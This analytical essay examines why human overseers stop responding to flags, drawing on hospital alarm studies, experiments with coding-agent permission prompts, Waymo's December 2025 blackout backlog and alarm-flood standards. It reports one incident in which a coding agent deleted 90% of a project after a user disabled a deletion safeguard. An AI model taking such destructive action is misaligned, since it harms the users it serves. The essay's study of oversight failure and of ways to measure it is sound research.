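Reliance is harder to measure because it requires a record of what operators do without prompting. The simplest method is to compare how often they check unflagged cases with and without the system. Suppose developers normally read 30% of an agent's changes, but only 10% of the unflagged ones once a tool starts flagging risky changes. If the tool misses ten serious faults and developers spot every fault in the changes they read, they will find about one of the ten instead of three. The override rate would be the same in either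 case.

Users who interrupt a coding agent that has not asked for help must have been watching it, so interruptions are partial evidence of how much users rely on the agent. In Penda's data, the share of visits in which the model's first check of some part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. That share should have risen if clinicians had been relying on the tool to catch their mistakes. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were learning from it, although a study of under three months can't rule out a later loss of skill.

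### Checking whether operators are paying attention

Three further measures can reveal a decline in attention that the approval rate does not show. The figures below are for an invented team that supervises coding agents.

| | January | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Median time on easy requests | 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Median time on difficult requests | 25 seconds | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |
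| Planted dangerous requests refused | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The approval rate barely changes. Response times fall, but on easy requests this could be practice. A fall on difficult requests is more worrying, because nobody can read a twenty-line script in two seconds. An operator who is paying attention should take longer over harder cases, so a shrinking gap between response times on easy and difficult requests is a warning sign. The team should define difficulty in advance, for example by the length of a command and whether it is reversible.

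Review time should be measured from when the operator opens the request. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, measures the hours from when the code is submitted to when it is reviewed. That interval includes the time the code spent waiting, so it could shorten because reviewers were less busy, even if they read just as carefully.

Planted requests are the most direct test, because the evaluator knows in advance that operators should reject them. The share that operators approve is an estimate of how often they override warranted flags. Approving a planted request must have no real effect, and the team should tell operators that tests happen but not when.

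A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of how often operators refuse them. If operators refuse 16 of 20, their true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, so the fall to 12 in March could be chance, but the fall to 4 in June almost certainly isn't. Adding more plants would make the estimate more precise but might make operators unusually alert. At one plant in every 500 requests, a team of 20 people who each receive 100 requests a day would see 20 plants in a working week, which is enough to track the team from month to month but not to rank its members.

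Planted cases can also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make operators look better than they are. Reviewing a random sample of real overrides each month guards against this, but it leads to arguments over which flags were warranted.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

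An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties when it took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

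Article 14 sets no numerical measure of oversight, such as a limit on override rates, a minimum share of dangerous cases that overseers must catch or a standard for how long they should spend on each decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that rules of this kind describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A supplier could provide clear instructions, a training course and a stop button, and still have overseers who approve almost everything without reading it. To check whether oversight works, a regulator could ask for the results of planted tests and a reviewed sample of overrides.

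## Why people stop responding to frequent alerts

Planted requests can show that operators have become less attentive, but not why. This is usually called alert fatigue, a decline in operators' response to flags as they see more of them. People often use the term as if it named a cause. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition in which repeated exposure gradually desensitises doctors to an alert. That definition assumes one explanation, but at least four could account for the same decline.

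- Habituation is a weaker response to anything that keeps repeating, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. The alerts don't have to be wrong.
- Learned distrust comes from false alarms. They teach operators that the source is unreliable, so the next warning carries less weight even if it is true.
- Overload means that flags and other work arrive faster than operators can deal with them, so some flags get a glance or nothing.
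- A reasonable decision to ignore a source needs no lapse of attention at all. Operators may have noticed that it is usually wrong and concluded that checking costs more than it saves.

The last explanation is that operators weigh the harm a response could prevent against the effort of checking a flag, the same comparison that sets an agent's threshold. At 15% precision, checking is worthwhile only if the harm prevented would outweigh the effort by at least about seven to one. An operator who ignores flags for this reason is making a choice rather than being tired or careless, but may have misjudged the precision or may care less about the harm than the employer or the patient does.

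| Main cause | What operators would do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Respond less to a flag the more often they have seen it, even if it is always right, and respond again when its appearance changes | Vary how flags look and retire old ones |
| Learned distrust | Respond less after false alarms, including to other flags from the same source | Raise precision and tell operators when flags proved right |
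| Overload | Respond less when flags or other tasks pile up, and recover when the pile shrinks | Send fewer flags at once or add operators |
| Reasonable decision | Ignore flags that rarely matter but still respond quickly to serious ones | Remove the flags that rarely matter or make checking cheaper |

Treating the wrong cause of ignored alerts can make the problem worse. If nurses ignore an alarm because it is usually false, making it louder might win back their attention for a few weeks but give them more reason to distrust it.

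### False alarms in the laboratory

In experiments described in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Because this happened after only one cancelled threat, it suggests that fear fell more from lost credibility than from long repetition, though familiarity with the procedure may explain some of the drop. The experiments measured fear, but people can still act on a warning that no longer frightens them.

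In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were real, for example, these students would respond to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

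Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. If a quarter of alarms are real, someone who responds to a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. Responding to every alarm is best if a missed alarm does more than three times as much harm as a needless response, and ignoring every alarm is best if it does less. A reasonable decision would therefore lead to one extreme or the other, so matching looks like learned distrust.

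Responding to alerts only as often as they are warranted could also undo most of the benefit of a good model. In the example of 10,000 cases, both systems raised 90 warranted flags. If operators could not tell good flags from bad and responded to 15% of the first system's flags, matching its precision, they would respond to about 14 of the 90. With the second system's 48% precision, they would respond to about 43. Real operators can usually tell something about a flag, so they should do better than this.

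In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon found that people did worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when the aid's reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid after it has become bad enough to harm their performance. This overreliance is the opposite of alert fatigue, and it means that nobody can count on operators to abandon a bad system at the right moment.

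The 70% figure is easy to misapply because these studies measure reliability rather than precision, which also depends on the base rate. An aid that detects 75% of events and wrongly flags 25% of non-events has 75% precision in an experiment where half the trials contain an event, but only about 3% where 1% of cases do. A technical note by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the same difficulty with software that warns controllers of future conflicts between aircraft. The software's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

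### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Outside the laboratory, frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that had warned US air traffic controllers of possible mid-air conflicts. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share varied between control centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but there was no sign that controllers were ignoring the true ones or responding to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

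If the controllers had been probability matching, they would have ignored true and false alerts alike. They could avoid this because they were already watching the aircraft on radar and could check an alert with a glance. Participants in alarm experiments usually have another task to attend to and little evidence apart from the alarm itself. The controllers' alerts were also correct more than half the time, a much higher rate than for most hospital alarms.

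An operator's ability to check a flag for themselves may therefore matter as much as the flag's precision. A developer who can see which files a command would delete is in a similar position to the controllers. A developer who sees only a script's name has to trust the agent, refuse, or stop work to read the script.

### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound far more often than those conflict alerts, and far more of their alarms are false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm for 31 days in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

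Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. Brushing one's teeth could produce a signal that looked like a dangerous rhythm.

True alarms did not always require action either. Drew and colleagues found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred among more than 3,000 false alarms for the same condition.

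The totals depend heavily on a few patients. One person accounted for 45% of the alarms the nurses judged, because the monitor missed heartbeats when the signal was weak in most of its leads. Another had a persistent irregular heartbeat and set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The typical patient's alarms may have been false less often than the headline figure suggests. Drew and colleagues did not measure how staff responded, so their study gives a reason nurses might stop responding but no evidence that they did.

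For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the child's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action by that standard.

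The researchers measured how long nurses took to enter the room or look through its window when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was inside. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Potentially critical alarms | Minutes until half had a response | Minutes until 90% had a response |
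|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A hospital that monitored only the median would have missed this slowdown.

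These results fit all four explanations. A nurse who has answered 40 alarms from a restless baby may have habituated to the sound, learned to distrust that baby's monitor, fallen behind on other work, or reasonably concluded that the baby is still restless. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. The hospital's phone messages also made alarms harder to judge, because they gave the room number and the word "monitor" but not what was wrong.

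Bonafide's team later filmed another 551 hours of care and modelled several influences together. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. This difference would be hard to explain if nurses had simply stopped hearing alarms. The researchers suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to decide which alarms might be life-threatening, which is closer to a reasonable decision than to inattention.

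Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, nurses would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start. Tiredness alone could cause this, in which case a hospital would address it with shorter shifts or more breaks rather than better monitors.

A Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker link between alarm volume and speed. It analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the least severe within 132 seconds. Confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for the most severe alarms, and for every 4.8 extra for the least severe. But staff can confirm an alarm without going to the patient, so fast confirmation doesn't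 show that care was prompt.

Newer devices have not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off.

### Repetition or workload

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested rival explanations for alert fatigue. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

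One study tested for overload by comparing clinicians with different amounts and kinds of work. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the chance that a clinician would accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher.

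If each additional reminder caused the 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 reminders per visit. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have sicker patients or differ in other ways.

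Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to test for habituation, which they call desensitisation. If clinicians had grown used to the reminders, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, and late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians also typically received thousands of other reminders a year, so they may have been used to the format before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Those alerts concerned research rather than the patient's care, so doctors may have had less reason to keep reading them.

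Ancker and colleagues interpret their findings as support for overload, but reasonable decisions by clinicians to override reminders could explain them at least as well. The study counted each clinician's visits per year, which measures how much they work but not how rushed each visit is, so it hardly tested time pressure. Repeated reminders also give clinicians little new information. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats. A doctor who decided in March that a patient doesn't need a test has little reason to decide differently in May. Even when clinicians had accepted the first reminder, they overrode 52% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already done what it recommended.

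### A decade of drug-allergy alerts

People often cite rising override rates as proof of alert fatigue. In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues analysed 611,192 alerts from two large Boston hospitals. Each alert warned that a patient might be allergic to a drug a clinician was ordering. Clinicians overrode 83.3% of the alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they followed fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

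Fatigue could have caused that fall, but so could a change in the alerts, the patients or the staff. The share of alerts that involved opioid painkillers rose from 39% in an earlier study at one of the hospitals to 48% in this one. That change can explain only a little of the fall, because clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid alerts and about 84% of the others. At those rates, a nine-point increase in the opioid share would raise the overall override rate by only about half a percentage point. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (2015), by the same team, found that overrides of opioid alerts alone had also risen.

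Repeated alerts are a more plausible explanation for the increase in the override rate. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, and about 72% of alerts were repeats. If these two rates had stayed constant, the share of repeats would have had to rise by about 35 percentage points to explain the whole increase. That would be a large change, but hospitals' allergy records accumulate over ten years, and a patient who keeps returning will set off the same alert each time.

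Many of the doctors who overrode alerts in 2013 can't have been the same people as in 2004, so the trend doesn't show how individual doctors' responses changed with exposure. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers would have to follow individual doctors, compare alerts of similar relevance, and check whether each doctor responded less often after seeing more alerts.

The reasons clinicians gave also suggest more than one cause. In 51% of cases, they wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, which is a good reason to ignore an allergy alert if it is true. But another 31% of the reasons were vague or empty. Some were a single letter, such as "a", which looks much more like habit or haste. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after clinicians overrode allergy alerts, and it reported that harm was infrequent.

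Asking staff whether they feel fatigued does not reliably show whether they still respond to alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff said they felt little fatigue from unhelpful alerts because they no longer relied on them. Those staff could score as the least fatigued in the hospital on a questionnaire, even though they would probably not respond to a warranted alert of that kind.

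### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested the same decline with a coding agent. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

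The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had each reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

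Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

Repeated prompts during the session can explain only part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on and about 95% by the end. Even if fatigue caused the whole increase, about seven in eight of the late misses would have happened anyway. Perhaps the testers didn't understand the commands, never read prompts of this kind, or assumed that a study would not let them do damage. Some may have developed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, which a study of single sessions can't measure.

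The fall from 17% to 5% could also be partly an artefact of how the test was run. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command across a fixed number of prompts. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who worked fastest and read least from the start. If the fall is real, habituation is only one possible explanation. Fifty harmless prompts in a row are good evidence that the next will be harmless too, so a tester who then read less carefully was responding sensibly to experience, even though the result was bad.

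The 13.6% may not apply elsewhere for other reasons too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if files disappeared. A developer whose own work is at stake might be more careful, or might be under more pressure to finish. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few testers always read prompts or many occasionally do. Anthropic was also using the results to support making the classifier the default in its product. Accounting for these limits probably wouldn't turn 13.6% into a good catch rate, but the figure could be quite different in a company's own code base.

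A follow-up experiment could separate the causes by randomly assigning some testers to see the dangerous command as the fifth prompt and others as the sixtieth. Half of the late group would get a prompt with a new layout. If they caught the command as often as the early group, habituation would be the likely cause. Giving some testers twice as long to finish would test for overload. Telling others that one prompt in 20 was dangerous would show how much the low catch rate came from expecting no danger.

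### What users and developers report

Some real users turn the prompts off, a response that the testers' results don't cover. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review was a factor in 105 of its 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking. One user had disabled a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

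The paper attributes turning prompts off to decision fatigue, since leaving them on can mean answering hundreds in a session. But the reports come mostly from public bug trackers, forums and social media, where people describe what went wrong but not how many prompts they had answered before changing the setting. The reports also leave out everyone who turned prompts off without a problem, so the 80 cases can't be used to estimate how risky that is. Some of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

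People now commonly turn prompts off, a deliberate choice that habituation doesn't explain. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

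*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study, drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about how they handle permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

The interviews illustrate several explanations. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring", which sounds like habituation. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, described skipping review and only testing the result, a case of overload. Three paid less attention when the agent was confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which is reasonable if the sandbox works.

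Developers may approve a coding agent's requests without reading them because they have come to trust the agent, whereas nurses who ignore alarms have usually lost trust in the monitor. Of the practitioners surveyed, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Better agents could therefore make this kind of inattention worse, because users would have even less reason to expect a dangerous request.

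Most practitioners (76.6%) said they still checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The nurses were similarly selective, responding much faster to lethal heart rhythms. The practitioners reported taking much more care than the testers showed, although the testers faced a clearly dangerous command. Part of this gap may come from the different settings, and part from people overestimating their own vigilance. The survey relied on volunteers, many of whom may have had strong views about permissions, and it did not observe their behavior.

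The study draws a practical conclusion about tools that learn from users' past decisions. If a developer approves the same kind of request 30 times, the tool might infer that the developer wants it approved automatically. But the approvals may reflect a deadline or a habit, and if attention declines as it did among the testers, the developer would have considered the later ones least. A tool that gave every approval equal weight would then treat a lapse of attention as permission to approve future requests automatically.

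## How many escalations operators can handle

Attentive operators can fall behind even when every escalation is reasonable. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

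### Requests that were harmless one at a time

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had been handling dark traffic signals since noon with few problems. At about 5 PM, requests began to rise far above their usual number. At 5:55 PM, the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

A single request does little harm, because an assistant usually answers promptly and the waiting car delays the drivers behind it by only a few seconds. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller, and they worked in smaller outages. In a large power cut, hundreds of cars send the same kind of request at once. Each waiting car also blocks the road, which can cause other cars to send new requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant may then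 have to free one car before an answer to another is of any use, so taking requests in order of arrival can waste time. Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would.

After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It seems to have misread Waymo's filing, which counts 1,593 stops, not cars. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, so they averaged nearly two stops each. The count includes every stop of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, and Waymo says some had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop that long.

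Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car manually in at least 63 cases, including some where the car had already parked out of the way.

A few of the stops did serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 PM encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building soon after 5:30 PM. Firefighters also had to move a car at the substation itself, but they arrived there at about 2:20 PM, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't easily explain that obstruction.

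The city's emergency dispatchers then had to wait in a second queue. Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, reporting that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing mentions only the surge. Adding assistants wouldn't prevent failures of the kind CBS describes, because the cars couldn't reach them.

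### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in that region then "don't even need to reach out" at dark lights, a Waymo manager says in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This makes sense because the cars were all asking about the same fact, so one person who knows the power is off can answer for the whole fleet. Waymo also created a system for prioritizing problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

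Shared answers suit a kind of event that Waymo has already seen, but after an earthquake the questions might differ from street to street. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff could handle unfamiliar questions, but a company would have to pay them to be available all year for a few hours of use. The two approaches work best together, with shared answers for questions the company can foresee and backup staff for the rest.

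Outsiders have little data for judging how much spare capacity Waymo needs. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, though it released the count of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase capacity. SFCTA adds that Waymo would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars, but the company had already published both numbers in *Advice, not control* (2026). In February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

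To tell from that ratio whether 70 is enough, we also need to know how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

### Waiting time in a simple queue

As flags become more frequent, waiting time rises slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose that one operator can clear μ flags an hour and that λ flags arrive. In the simplest model, the average time from a flag's arrival to its answer is

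average time in hours = 1 / (μ − λ)

An operator who clears 30 flags an hour spends an average of two minutes on each. At 24 arrivals an hour, a flag is cleared an average of 10 minutes after it arrives, including eight minutes of waiting. At 28 arrivals an hour, the average rises to 30 minutes.

| Flags arriving per hour | Share of time operator is busy | Average minutes until answered | Flags waiting or under review, on average | Flags that take over 30 minutes |
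|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 | 9 | 22% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 | 14 | 37% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 | 29 | 61% |
| 30 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

Even at exactly 30 arrivals an hour, the queue grows in the long run, because an operator who is idle during a quiet spell can't use those minutes later.

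Unnecessary flags delay responses to the warranted ones. If a system raises 28 flags an hour and four of them are unnecessary, removing those four cuts the average response time by two-thirds. If responses are useless after 30 minutes, the share that come too late falls from 37% to 5%. Timely recall therefore improves even though the system catches no additional cases.

The formula assumes that flags arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the operator takes flags in order of arrival, never tires and never drops one. Finally, it assumes that the queue has run long enough for the average to settle, which can take longer than a shift when arrivals are close to the operator's capacity. If every review took exactly two minutes, the averages would be 6 minutes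 at 24 arrivals an hour and 16 minutes at 28, and they would still grow without limit as arrivals approached 30.

Sharing one queue among several operators makes answers much faster. If ten operators receive 240 flags an hour, each is still busy 80% of the time, but a flag takes only about 2.4 minutes because it waits only when all ten are occupied. A large team can therefore answer quickly while working quite close to its limit, and managers may not notice how little room it has for a surge. If arrivals exceed 300 an hour, this team's backlog also grows until the surge ends.

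A daily average doesn't show such surges. The same single operator could have two ten-hour days that each bring 240 flags, an average of 24 an hour. On the first day, 24 arrive every hour. On the second, 60 arrive in one early hour and 20 in each of the other nine. The operator clears 30 of the 60 in that hour, leaving 30, so a flag that arrives at the end of it waits about an hour. The backlog then shrinks by only ten an hour, so clearing it takes three more hours. Half of the day's flags arrive during the surge or while the operator is clearing the backlog.

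A power cut also breaks the assumption that flags arrive independently, because it causes many cars to send requests at once. If all 7,000 crossings in San Francisco had needed a one-minute check, and those checks had been spread evenly over the eleven hours from noon, they would have kept about 11 assistants busy. This is only a rough guide, because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long assistants took to answer them, but it suggests that assistants might have managed the day's total if the requests had not bunched together.

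A team should therefore record arrivals in short periods, such as ten minutes, along with the longest wait and the age of the oldest unanswered flag. It should also check the quality of the answers, because operators can shorten a queue by reading less. At 28 arrivals an hour, an operator who spends one minute on each flag instead of two cuts the average time until an answer from 30 minutes to less than two. The average would improve this much even if the operator had begun to approve everything.

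### Rules on capacity

California's regulators and legislators have tried several ways to make robotaxi companies keep enough people available. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that new state rules give companies 30 seconds to answer when the police, a fire crew or another emergency service calls. The requirement would shorten the dispatchers' wait, but it doesn't cover the queue of cars waiting for operators.

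An earlier version of a state bill, SB 1246, went further and required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, which opposes the bill, argues that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help. The queue model supports that objection, because waiting time depends on the number of requests and how long each takes, so cars that need less help could need fewer assistants. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet, the ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. But a ratio is easy to check, and a rule based on request rates would require data that the companies refuse to publish.

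By June, the bill instead required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). No company could guarantee this if the requirement is taken literally, because more requests could always arrive at once than there are people to answer them. In the example of ten operators each busy 80% of the time, about 41% of flags would have to wait at least briefly. A workable rule would set a time limit and the share of requests that must meet it, and would apply separately to surges.

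The version that became law on 30 September 2026 requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) includes no ratio of remote staff to cars. Enough connections don't ensure that anyone is free to answer, so the law may not prevent another backlog. It also requires companies to give the state quarterly data on emergencies and immobilised cars, and the state must publish summaries. These provisions take effect in July 2028.

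The law also requires companies to notify local officials of a fleetwide emergency. The committee had warned that the June draft defined such emergencies so broadly that notices about minor incidents could overload officials. The enacted version covers only events that may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response. Without a limit like this, a rule meant to relieve dispatchers could give them more unnecessary flags.

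Robotaxis contributed to a second gridlock on 4 July 2026, and San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor complained that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly did not work as designed. No public evidence shows that a backlog of requests caused that gridlock.

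Rules on response speed also need an accuracy measure. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

### Alarm floods in industry

Refineries and power stations dealt with overloaded operators decades before robotaxis existed. In July 1994, an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds. The accident prompted much of the guidance on operator overload.

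The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). An American standard, ISA-18.2, came out in 2009. Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, lists typical targets for one operator and the levels at which a plant should act. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that plants often copy such targets from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and a similar international standard.

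| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | over 3 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of all alarms from the 10 most frequent | under 1–5% | over 20% |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | 0 | over 5 |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | under 5 on any day | over 5 |
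| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
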